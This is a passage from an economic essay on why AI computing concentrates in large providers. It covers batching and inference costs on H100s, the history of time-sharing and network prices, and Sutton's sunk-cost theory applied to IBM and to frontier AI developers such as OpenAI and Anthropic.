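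Finally, a very large operator can design its own chips. Like training a model, this is a fixed cost that only large volumes can justify. Google's TPUv7 has almost the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed as Nvidia's H100, so its basic design does not explain its advantage. Yuan and Long attribute the advantage to the links between chips, performance per watt and Google's own cost structure.

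### How batching works

For AI, the largest measured saving comes from answering many people at once. It works like this:

1. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does about two arithmetic operations per weight.
2. Reading is the slow part. In the time that an H100 takes to read one byte, it can do about 590 operations. If each weight takes up one byte, a single user needs only two of them, and the arithmetic units stand idle more than 99% of the time.
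3. If the chip handles several requests together, it reads the weights once and uses them for all. A second user gets a token from the same read, in almost the same time, and output nearly doubles.
4. The gain stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. On these figures that happens at about 295 users.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for this. Each step takes either the time to read the weights, p × N / B, or the time to do the arithmetic, 2 × N × b / C, whichever is longer. Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes read per second, C the operations per second and b the number of requests in the batch. The chip time per token is the step time divided by b. Once the batch is large enough that the two times are equal, adding requests slows every user down without reducing the chip time per token, so further requests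 should go to another chip.

Real chips fall far short of this ideal. By the formula, an H100 could produce over 100,000 tokens a second from a model with 8 billion one-byte weights, but Patil measured a peak of 8,155. One reason is that the chip must separately read each conversation's cache, which stores the text so far in a form the model can use and grows with each token. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from one request to 64 at once multiplied output by 42 for short answers but only by about 19 to 22 for long ones. Sharing a chip therefore saves less for AI agents and models that reason at length, because they produce a lot of text.

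Patil also measured how batching affects cost, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on one H100 rented at $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
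| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The busiest chip produced text at about a 24th of the cost of the quietest, but nearly all of the saving was reached by 25 requests a second. Beyond that, users waited longer and the cost barely fell. These costs assume that somebody else pays for the other H100 in the same server, and they double otherwise. The requests were random text with no repeated passages to reuse, so a real service would probably do better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also reports falling marginal cost and diminishing returns to scale.

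Twenty-five requests a second is about 2.2 million a day. That is a lot for a small firm but very little for a cloud provider, and it fills only one chip. A medium-sized company running a small model can therefore get almost all the benefit of batching.

Large models need many more users to keep their chips busy. Many of the best are "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide part of the network into sections called experts and send each token to only a few. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. It sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert gets a 32nd of the work. By Yuan and Long's estimate, it would take about 4,700 simultaneous users to fill an H100's arithmetic units, but a server with eight H100s has memory for only about 2,200 conversations. Spreading the experts over many servers solves this, because each chip then holds only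 a few experts and thousands of users can keep them all busy.

Yuan and Long calculate that running DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 per million tokens on one eight-chip server with 16 users, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 chips. They conclude that scale "concentrates the market". The 80-fold gap is probably overstated, because their paper promotes a rival chip for small operators and compares the cluster with a lightly loaded server. With 100 users, the same server's cost falls to $9.41, still about 36 times the cluster's, though each user then gets text more slowly than most people read.

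Even so, 96 chips are a tiny part of the world's supply, since the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would make more than 200,000 such clusters. Batching can explain why hosted AI is cheaper than a private server, but not why five companies own most of the chips. It favours popular models more than large companies, because requests can share a read of the weights only if they use the same model. Any provider with a few thousand simultaneous users can run an open-weight model at close to the lowest cost, while only a closed model's developer and its partners can serve that model's users.

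### What cheaper chips would change

Pooling and batching save money mainly because idle chips are expensive. If H100s rented for a tenth of the price, Patil's least busy chip would still cost 24 times as much per token as the busiest, but the difference would fall from $7.29 per million tokens to 73 cents. At some point the difference is too small for people to care about. Personal computers sat idle for most of the day, which would have been unacceptable for a mainframe, but hardly anyone minded because they were cheap.

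The advantage of scale also depends on which part of the chip gets cheaper. Cheaper arithmetic alone would make batching more important, since each chip would need more users to keep it busy. Nvidia's RTX Spark, a 2026 chip for laptops and small desktops, can already do about 830 operations for each byte it reads, against the H100's 590. Cheaper and faster memory would help the lone user. The chip that Yuan and Long promote, Skymizer's HTX-301, has less arithmetic capacity and plenty of ordinary memory. They estimate that a $28,000 server with these chips could run DeepSeek-R1 for two people at about $12 per million tokens. That is about 46 times the cost per token of the 96-chip cluster. They also estimate that eight servers could serve 16 people at the same cost per token, which would be constant returns to scale, as Mendelson found for the computers of the 1980s.

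Bulk discounts would shrink along with chip prices. The saving from designing chips in-house would probably shrink too, because much of it is the margin that Google would otherwise pay to Nvidia. Savings on power and staff would remain and become a larger share of the total. If the $350,000 server cost $35,000, electricity would make up a third of its hourly cost instead of a twentieth, and the engineer's salary would not fall. The energy efficiency of local chips would then matter more.

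This assumes that models stay the same size. If developers use cheaper chips to run larger models, a machine that can hold the best model will still be too expensive for one person to leave idle.

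## The cost of reaching a distant computer

Sharing a large computer saves money only if the savings exceed the cost of reaching it. In the 1960s many people in the industry thought the savings soon would, and expected organisations to buy computing from a "computer utility" much as they bought electricity. Manley Irwin, the resident computer expert at the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 1966 that data centres would probably be selling computing power to the public within a decade. History of Computer Communications traces General Electric's confidence in 1969 partly to a belief that within a couple of decades an in-house computer would be as rare as a company-owned power plant.

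Electricity was a reasonable model for computing. According to a 2005 article by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, later republished on his blog, Rough Type (2015), Americans had built 50,000 private generating plants by 1902, compared with 3,600 central stations run by utilities. Utilities' share of the country's electricity production rose from 40% in 1907 to 80% in 1930. Large turbines had made power cheaper to generate in bulk, and alternating current could carry it a long way, whereas direct current from the first stations had reached only about a mile. Computing in the 1960s had a counterpart to the turbine in Grosch's law, the rule that larger machines computed more cheaply, but it had no counterpart to alternating current for long-distance delivery.

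In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964), a professor at MIT, found several weaknesses in the comparison between computing and electricity. Users steer a computation as it runs, while electricity flows one way, and supervising many small users could raise the cost of computing several times over. Greenberger also noted that computing, like electricity, cannot be stored, so a computer utility would need enough capacity for its busiest hour. But he did not see distance as a serious obstacle. He thought existing communication lines were so advanced that the utilities were unlikely to want networks of their own, but the largest time-sharing companies ended up building them.

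### The growth of time-sharing

Time-sharing was the first serious attempt at a computer utility. MIT demonstrated it in November 1961, and General Electric was the first manufacturer to emphasise it. The price appealed to small firms. In the mid-1960s Time magazine reported that a company could pay $350 a month for 25 hours on a large GE computer, while renting its own computer normally cost $13,000 a month. At $14 an hour, a firm would have had to keep five or six terminals busy throughout office hours before its own machine became cheaper.

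Experts told the magazine that time-sharing would make up at least half of a $5 billion computer business by 1970. *Business Week* later forecast a market of $2.5 billion within five years. Revenue reached that level later than forecast, and only on a broader definition that included remote batch processing, in which customers sent in whole jobs and waited for the results. Datapro's *All About Time-Sharing and Remote Computing Services*, a buyer's guide from October 1980, put revenue on this definition at $20 million in 1966 and $3.5 billion in 1979.

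Time-sharing may have taken some sales from computer makers. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008), in *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*, estimated that computer shipments grew by about 20% a year before 1965 and 11% a year from 1965 to 1978, after allowing for changes in prices and national income. They considered the slowdown consistent with customers renting time instead of buying machines, but did not claim to have proved it. IBM launched System/360 in 1964, so time-sharing was not the only thing that changed.

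### What the telephone line cost

Customers usually reached the computer over an ordinary telephone line, and they used very little of the capacity they paid for. Datapro put that capacity at 4,800 bits a second or more, while a teletypewriter sent 110, about 2% of that. The line also stayed open while the user was thinking. Datapro warned that communications could easily be the largest part of the bill unless the supplier offered free or fixed-price local access.

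History of Computer Communications, citing Irwin's 1966 article, reports that telephone charges made time-sharing unprofitable beyond about one hundred miles. That limit fits the mid-1960s better than later years, because the big suppliers began leasing lines and sending many customers' traffic over them at once. By 1980 Tymshare, one of the largest, leased more than 50,000 miles of line, and GE's customers could connect with a local call in over 600 cities in 22 countries. Customers then paid less for distance on each call, but suppliers had to pay for a large network.

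Slow lines also limited the kinds of work people could send. Time-sharing suited engineers well because they typed in a few numbers and asked for a lot of calculation, but businesses usually wanted a little calculation on a large file. One of Datapro's examples is a file of 10,000 records, each 80 characters long. Sending it at 30 characters a second, a common terminal speed in 1980, would have taken more than seven hours. Keeping it on the distant computer's disks would have cost $400 a month at a typical price. Business work did not bring in more revenue than scientific and engineering work until 1979.

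### Why customers left

In 1980 Datapro described remote computing as a healthy, fast-growing business. *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service* (Campbell-Kelly, 2009) dates the industry's collapse to around 1983 or 1984 and attributes it to the personal computer. Regular users were paying perhaps $300 a month for remote computing, so a PC would pay for itself in well under a year. A PC also responded immediately and needed no telephone line.

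Gary Myers, a former Tymshare manager, remembered an even bigger gap at the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009). In tests Tymshare ran in the late 1970s, a PC costing about $5,000 typically matched the computing power that customers got for $5,000 a month. Myers was recalling this thirty years later, not citing price data, and a customer who spent $300 a month would have needed 17 months to recover $5,000. But the two accounts are consistent if the heaviest users, who had also been paying the most towards the network, had the most to gain by leaving. Myers said that Tymshare still had to pay for its network and data centres, while selling took up a growing share of revenue because customers were harder to win.

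The businesses that lasted longest tended to depend on shared data. Interactive Data Corporation, another supplier, turned to selling financial data, and its managers called what was left of their old business "dirty old timesharing". Tymshare connected travel agents to the airlines' separate reservation systems, and that work grew through the 1980s. A PC could do arithmetic as well as a mainframe, but travel agents still needed the airlines' systems to see which seats were free.

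### Where a job should run

In general, a distant machine is worth using when R + T < L, where R is its price per job, T is the cost of moving the data there and back, and L is the cost of doing the job on a local machine.

L depends heavily on how busy the local machine is, because its owner has to recover its price from the jobs it does. IBM opened its first punched-card bureau in 1932 on the same principle. Campbell-Kelly explains that a bureau tended to charge more per transaction than an in-house installation cost, but a customer with few transactions still saved money by using it. Time-sharing appealed to customers for the same reason until the PC cut L so far that even a mostly idle machine was affordable.

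Gray (2003), a Microsoft researcher, quantified the rule in *Distributed Computing Economics*. He estimated that a dollar would buy either one gigabyte of long-distance traffic or about 10 trillion processor instructions, so sending one byte cost as much as executing 10,000 instructions. A job that needed fewer instructions per byte was cheaper to run beside the data, even if the distant computer was free. Gray wanted a wide margin and concluded that only jobs with around 100,000 or more instructions per byte were worth sending.

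Few jobs met the threshold of 100,000 instructions per byte. SETI@home did. It used volunteers' idle computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, and each computer worked for 12 hours on half a megabyte of data. Rendering images for the film *Toy Story 2* also qualified, at 200,000 to 600,000 instructions per byte. Detecting stars and galaxies in telescope images took about 10,000, which only broke even. *Petascale Computational Systems*, written a few years later for scientists with very large data sets, kept the same threshold.

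For 40 years, telecommunications prices had fallen much more slowly than those of other information technology, and Gray warned that his analysis would fail if that changed. He saw no obvious sign of a change, but it had probably already begun. The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* (2018) gives the bulk price network operators paid to carry internet traffic as about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 and $0.02 in 2017. Households and phone users pay far more. The bulk price fell 60,000-fold, halving about every 14 months. By comparison, the number of transistors on a chip has usually doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law.

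### A reverse personal computing revolution

The Oxford Internet Institute used the same comparison of prices to explain why computing dispersed and then became centralised again. It says that in the 1980s, affordable chips could handle so much data that connecting to a central mainframe was too expensive, so organisations and even individual workers did their computing locally. From the late 1990s, fibre-optic cables and later 5G made connections cheap, while chip shortages, energy prices and concern about the climate made computing more expensive. Both changes favoured large data centres. The institute calls this a "reverse personal computing revolution".

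The project ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Competition regulators suspected Amazon, Microsoft and Google of abusing their power in the cloud, but evidence was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to know whether costs alone could explain the concentration. Their public summary mentions economic models but includes no equations or estimates and lists no resulting papers, so their explanation is a plausible hypothesis.

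Its claim about connections has strong support, but its claim about the cost of computing is harder to reconcile with the cloud's early growth. The Technology Policy Institute cites estimates that the price of cloud processing fell by about half between 2009 and 2016 and the price of storage by 70% to 80%. Companies moved to the cloud while computing was getting cheaper, so later shortages may have reinforced the move but cannot have started it.

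Cheap connections alone also cannot centralise computing. If T falls to zero, the rule becomes R < L, so the distant machine must still be cheaper than the local one. By the 1980s, Mendelson had found that twice the money bought twice the computing, so the cloud's advantage had to come from something other than the size of its machines.

In Freedom to Tinker's *What Economic Forces Drive Cloud Computing?* (2009), the computer scientist Ed Felten suggested that one force is the cost of maintaining computers. He noted that cloud services may use more computing than a PC would. A user's email can sit on both the server and the laptop, for example, and programs run less efficiently inside a web browser. People accept this waste because hardware is cheap but expensive to look after. Someone has to install the right software, back up the data and update the spam filter, and a team of experts can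 do that for many users at once.

Gray's figures support Felten. In 2002 Google had 25 operations staff for 10,000 servers and two petabytes of data. Other companies reported needing an administrator for every 100 servers and another for every terabyte, which at Google's size would have meant more than 2,000 people. Campbell-Kelly also described the early PC as almost maintenance-free, but by 2009 regarded security and frequent software upgrades as major costs of running one's own systems. On these accounts, cheap connections allowed computing to return to the centre, and the cost of maintenance gave many customers a reason to move it there.

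### Sending an AI reply

AI is centralised for a different reason, because producing an answer takes expensive chips and the answer contains very little data. A reply of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters. On a 300 bit-per-second line, which carried about 30 characters a second, it would have taken over two minutes to arrive. At Datapro's typical connection charge of $5 to $15 an hour, that would have cost between 19 and 56 cents, before the telephone bill.

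Even at Gray's 2003 price, sending the same 4,000 characters costs four millionths of a dollar. By Yuan and Long's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, producing them costs about $0.00026 for the chips on a busy 96-chip cluster, or 65 times as much. Bulk network prices have fallen several thousandfold since 2003, so the true ratio in a data centre is far higher.

The question in AI is therefore almost entirely whether R is below L. On Yuan and Long's figures, batching makes the cluster dozens of times cheaper than a private server, so saving a few millionths of a dollar on the connection makes no difference. Long documents hardly change the result, because a million tokens of input is only about four megabytes and the chips have to process every token.

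By Gray's reasoning, generating AI text is close to an ideal job for a distant computer. DeepSeek-R1 does about 74 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 18 billion per character. Comparing that figure directly with Gray's threshold would exaggerate the case, because an operation on a modern AI chip costs perhaps a hundred-thousandth of what an instruction cost in 2003, but comparing costs in dollars leads to the same conclusion. Network prices are already too low to affect the choice, so further falls will do very little to centralise AI text. Only cheaper local computing could strongly push the work towards users' own machines.

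### Jobs that may stay local

A camera that sends five megabits a second all month produces about 1.6 terabytes. Sending that would cost about $1,600 at Gray's price, but 10 cents at the bulk price of 2017. A building with a good fibre connection therefore has little reason to process video locally just to save on traffic, though a camera on a mobile connection often does. If a camera only has to notice that somebody has entered a room, a cheap chip inside it can do that and send only the relevant pictures, which follows Gray's advice to filter data near its source. Generating video suits a distant machine much better, because the request is short, the chips do a lot of computing and only the finished clip comes back.

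Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A distance of 100 miles, which once made time-sharing uneconomic, now adds less than two milliseconds to a round trip, and 5,000 kilometres adds about 50. A chatbot's response time usually depends more on how busy the server is than on how far away it is. In Patil's tests, overloading a chip added more than two seconds to the typical wait.

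**Robots.** Small delays matter more when a machine is moving. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels three metres in a tenth of a second, and a walking robot may have to correct its balance many times in that period. A connection that is fast on average may still drop out at the wrong moment. Steering, balance and emergency stops should therefore run on board, even if a data centre could do the arithmetic more cheaply. Slower decisions, such as planning a route or working out what a spoken instruction means, can go to a larger model elsewhere.

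**Offline use.** A distant computer is useless without a connection. This affects ships, mines, some farms and military units, and everyone else during an outage. Their only alternative to a local model is no model, so they may accept one much weaker than the best hosted model. Users who are regularly offline are probably a small part of the market, since most office work and chatbot use already happens online.

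Laws, contracts or company policy can forbid an organisation to send out certain data, however cheap the connection. This is an old concern, and Datapro found small businesses nervous about keeping confidential files on a distant computer that strangers also used. But a hospital or bank that keeps its data on site usually does so on a shared server, which an outside company can also supply. In 1978 ADP, one of the big remote-computing firms, began to offer customers a dedicated DEC computer, either at their own site or in ADP's data centre. About a third chose the data centre. The rest had the machine on site but still got their computing service from ADP.

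Gray's advice to put computing near the data can also favour the cloud. When Gray wrote, following it usually meant computing in a company's own building, because most companies kept their files there. A company that has since moved its records to a cloud provider will find it easiest to run AI on them in the same place.

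## Fixed costs that rise with the market

In both the mainframe and AI markets, companies had to pay a large cost before they could sell anything, and that cost rose as the market grew. The money saved by sharing computers to run AI cannot explain why so few companies train the most capable models, because a company with 96 chips and a few thousand simultaneous users already gets most of the saving. Cheaper calculation on large machines also does not explain why IBM alone took about three-quarters of computer sales in the 1960s.

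Growth usually weakens the advantage that fixed costs give large firms, because more firms can cover those costs in a bigger market. Yet the computer market grew quickly in the 1960s and then lost two of its main manufacturers. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains how this can happen, and Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein's *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999) applies the explanation to IBM.

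### How many firms a market can support

Assume that customers spend a total of S a year whatever the price, and that every firm has to spend F a year on research however little it sells. If n identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the price settles at a level that leaves each of them 1/n of its sales after running costs. Each firm sells S/n, so it has S/n² left to pay for research. New firms enter until S/n² has fallen to F, which gives:

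n = √(S/F)

With a market of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion, there is room for five firms. If the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, there is room for ten, and each firm's share falls from 20% to 10%. If the fixed cost also quadruples, to $16 billion, there is still room for only five.

Sutton's theory explains why the fixed cost might keep pace with the market. Technology sets some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest factory that can run efficiently. With others, such as research and advertising, a firm can always spend more to make its product more attractive. Economists call these endogenous sunk costs: "endogenous" because the firm chooses how much to spend, and "sunk" because it cannot get the money back if it leaves. A better product takes customers from rivals, and the same share of customers is worth four times as much in a market four times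 as large. Firms therefore spend more as the market grows, and the extra sales pay for research instead of supporting new competitors.

The argument depends on four conditions:

1. A firm can improve its product by spending more in advance.
2. Enough customers will switch supplier or pay more for a better product.
3. A better product does not cost much more to make or run for each customer. Otherwise, firms that save on research can undercut it.
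4. The same product suits most of the market. If customers' needs differ widely, a small firm can serve one group well and ignore what the leader spends on the others.

Where all four conditions hold, the leading firms' market share stays above some minimum, however large the market becomes. *What do Firms Gain from Patenting?* (2021) found support for the theory in the information and communications industry. Patents raised firms' market shares there, but the evidence did not show that they raised profit margins. So heavy research spending may keep an industry concentrated without making its leaders unusually profitable.

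### IBM, General Electric and RCA

Before 1964 IBM sold several lines of computer that could not run each other's programs, some aimed at scientists and some at businesses. System/360 replaced them with a single family, so the same spending on design and software now served nearly every kind of customer. In 1966 Fortune put the cost of System/360 at $5 billion, compared with IBM's 1964 revenue of $3.2 billion. Most of the money went on factories and rental machines, which IBM needed in proportion to its sales. But designing the family and writing its operating system cost the same however many customers IBM had.

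Bresnahan and Greenstein used Sutton's theory to explain why so few general-purpose platforms survived. Any rival would have struggled to match IBM's spending. Even if only a tenth of the $5 billion went to development, spread over four years, matching that would have taken $125 million a year, or three-quarters of what IBM's nearest rival earned from computers in 1967.

General Electric (GE) had more revenue than IBM and could have paid to develop a full range of computers. But at the end of the 1960s, three of its businesses needed heavy investment at once: computers, nuclear reactors and jet engines. An internal task force compared them, and in 1970 GE sold most of its computer business to Honeywell. It kept time-sharing, which did not require a full range of machines.

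RCA tried to avoid part of the cost by imitating IBM. Its Spectra 70 computers, announced in 1964, could run many programs written for System/360, so RCA did not have to persuade customers to rewrite all their software. It still had to design the hardware, build a sales force and finance the machines it rented out. In 1970 IBM released System/370, and RCA responded with a new range that customers mostly used to replace older RCA machines. RCA left the business in September 1971 and wrote off about $490 million before tax.

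IBM's total revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 1960 to $7.5 billion in 1970. If the market as a whole grew about as fast, the simple formula implies that it could have supported twice as many firms had the cost of competing stayed constant. Instead, the number of IBM's main mainframe rivals, known as the Seven Dwarfs, fell from seven to five.

Two exits are a weak test of Sutton's theory, and they have other possible explanations. The US economy was in recession in 1970, RCA had chosen to compete with IBM almost machine for machine, and the Justice Department was accusing IBM of unlawful conduct. Customers also stayed with IBM because its machines were compatible with the software they already had. GE's exit fits the theory better than RCA's, because GE had the money to continue but concluded that it would earn more elsewhere.

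### The four conditions and frontier models

*Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), applies this kind of reasoning to AI in the most detail. It divides a developer's costs into three. Pre-training, which produces a general model, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, is a smaller fixed cost for each use. The cost of running the model rises with each answer but is comparatively low. The abstract of the version published in 2025 names a possible result as natural monopoly, a market that a single firm can supply more cheaply than two or more.

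AI developers can improve their products by spending more in advance. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and model performance, and Korinek and Vipra point out that these make investment less risky. Over 15 years, the compute used to train leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and spending on it grew about 3.1-fold. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 and suggest that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. At 3.1-fold a year from there, a model would cost about $350 billion in 2030 and pass a trillion in 2031. Korinek and Vipra expect growth to slow before AI takes up an impossible share of the economy.

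Developers spend only a small part of their research budgets on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of released models. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. All of this spending is a fixed cost, because OpenAI would have needed the same experiments whether it had one customer or a hundred million.

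There is less evidence on whether customers respond to quality. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to quality, since users had disliked three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions data-retention rules and a possible summer lull, so quality was probably not the only cause. Still, a few months of weaker models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth quickly.

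A language model suits a wider range of customers than System/360 did. Korinek and Vipra observe that one model can plan a holiday, check computer code, edit text and give health advice. A developer that improves its general model therefore improves its product in many markets at once. A rival that specialises in one market has to keep up with research that customers in the other markets help to pay for.

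Frontier models only partly meet the remaining condition, that a better product should cost little more to run. Developers can improve an answer by having the model reason for longer, but they pay for that reasoning every time somebody asks a question.

### Spending and revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Sutton's theory implies that fixed costs should rise in step with sales. OpenAI has published figures that seem to fit this almost perfectly. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, gives the company's computing capacity and annualised revenue.

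| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar says that compute limits sales, and that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it. If so, part of the match comes from capacity OpenAI bought to serve customers, which is not a fixed cost. Epoch AI estimates that research took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and about half in 2025, with inference taking the rest. On those estimates, research capacity grew at most about 3.2-fold in 2025, while revenue grew at least 3.3-fold. The two figures are close, but they are not evidence that research spending was growing faster than revenue.

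Under the natural monopoly argument, the number of firms falls only if the fixed cost grows faster than the market. If both triple every year, the number stays the same. Korinek and Vipra write that the rising cost of the best models reduces the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too. They do not claim to know whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

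A company's spending can exceed its sales for a time. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training. The $1.8 billion left after inference covered less than half the cost of training, so investors paid for the rest, expecting a larger market.

The market did grow. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, but its operating margin was 15% excluding share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations.

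Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion is due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, this is about $105 billion a year, roughly one and a half times current annual revenue. Customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract.

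Much of the $895 billion will buy capacity to serve customers, so only part of it is the cost of competing at the frontier. But capacity a company has agreed to pay for is a fixed cost until the contract ends, even if customers don't use it. Longer commitments can also lower the price of compute. Anthropic said it paid significantly more under short-term contracts than under multi-year deals. A newcomer that cannot promise payments years ahead therefore pays more for each answer as well as for research.

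A newcomer may not get the chips at all. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that AI chips used 9% of the output of N3, an advanced TSMC manufacturing process, in 2025, and projects 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the hyperscalers hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers that a newcomer could not soon obtain. This barrier should weaken once manufacturers build more capacity, whereas research spending can keep rising.

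### Price cuts, imitation and inference

In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models, Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* forecast a highly concentrated market. A little over a year later, they found that 16 laboratories had built models better than the original GPT-4. The fourth-ranked developer's best model was so close to OpenAI's that users would prefer OpenAI's answer only about 58% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They concluded that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

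Price competition was also fierce. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and leading developers barely covered their running costs. The essay *Up the Stack* argues that competition is likely to push the price of inference towards the cost of providing it, because models are so alike and switching between them is so easy. In the third quarter of 2026, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue, or 3.5% of the total.

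Low prices are good for customers, but they are not evidence that many developers will survive. In the simple formula, each of n firms keeps 1/n of its sales to pay for research. If they cut prices to running costs, none can recover any research spending, and the market can support only one. So if fixed costs stay the same, tougher price competition should eventually leave fewer firms.

Korinek and Vipra describe the same sequence among online platforms in the 2000s, when years of rapid entry and heavy losses left one or a few survivors. AI has already had exits. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in return for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that rising investment needs played an important part in these exits. Inflection, Adept and Character.ai are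 probably the nearest AI equivalents of GE and RCA, although they were much smaller relative to the market.

Prices have not fallen all the way to marginal cost, though. Anthropic reportedly had a gross margin of 40% in 2025, which is what the simple formula gives for a market of two or three firms.

Fast imitation is harder to reconcile with Sutton's theory. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the comparison with railways, whose high fixed costs kept rivals out. According to a summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, their main reason is that other developers can train nearly as good a model months later at a fraction of the cost. That fraction can be small. By Denain and Wu's figures, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in roughly a year, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024.

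Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that large-scale pre-training is no lasting advantage. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. He adds that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. The DeepSeek figure covers only the final training run, and the experiments before it usually cost far more. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved its spending to later stages of training, which are also fixed costs. Grogan declared the era over in March 2026, and by June Anthropic's quarterly revenue had passed $11 billion.

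Imitators also depend on the leaders' models. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to use in training. This method can bring a company close to the frontier at low cost, but not past it. Leaders and imitators seem to be coexisting. According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, because entry is expensive. Under Sutton's theory, there is a limit to how small the leaders' shares can become, but any number of cheaper firms can serve customers who don't need the best models.

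The philosopher Ord (2025) raises a different objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. AI companies have resembled software companies, whose high upfront costs and low costs per extra customer tend to leave only a handful of firms. But if the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into answering questions (inference) instead of pre-training, costs will rise with use, and small developers may have more room. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves results as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. A developer that cannot afford the larger training run might therefore get similar results by spending more on each answer and charging more for it.

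OpenAI's compute shifted towards inference between 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with this, although the reason could simply be that more people used ChatGPT. Ord also considers the possibility that developers use long reasoning to generate training data, or train each new model to give quickly the answers that the previous one needed long reasoning to reach. Developers would run this inference once for each model, so it would be a fixed cost and would favour large developers just as pre-training did.

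### What the theory predicts

Sutton's book also contains a way to calculate how many firms remain once they choose their own research spending. Let γ be the percentage by which a firm's fixed cost rises when it makes its product 1% better, where "1% better" means that customers would pay 1% more for it. Each firm raises its spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar, which happens when γF = 2S(n − 1)²/n³. Firms enter until F = S/n². Putting the two equations together removes both F and S:

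γ = 2(n − 1)²/n

The size of the market has disappeared. What determines the number of firms is how steeply the cost of quality rises.

| Cost of a product worth twice as much | γ | Firms the market can support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 2 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 6 |

More firms can compete when a better product costs much more to make, because each firm stops spending sooner and others can keep up. When improvement is cheap, firms improve their products further and fewer rivals can afford to follow. If scaling laws mean that each improvement needs many times the compute of the last, they should produce a small group of frontier developers rather than a single one.

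This is consistent with the usual count of three to five companies at the frontier, but the agreement is weak evidence. Nobody has measured γ for AI. Measuring it would require knowing how much more customers will pay for a better model, which varies by type of work. The calculation also assumes that firms are identical and all enter at once, and that running costs do not rise with quality.

The safer prediction is that a larger AI market will not, by itself, bring in many more frontier developers, and that the existing ones will keep raising their research budgets as sales grow. A sustained rise in the number of frontier developers while research budgets kept pace with sales would count against the theory, but a rise in the number a few months behind them would not.

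The theory doesn't predict which companies will remain, whether they will be independent, or how much money the others will lose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers that rent computers from them, so the remaining developers may not be independent. Losses may also differ from those in mainframes. RCA could not reuse its computer designs, but a developer that falls behind can rent its data centres to rivals, as SpaceX, which owns xAI, now does with Anthropic and Google.

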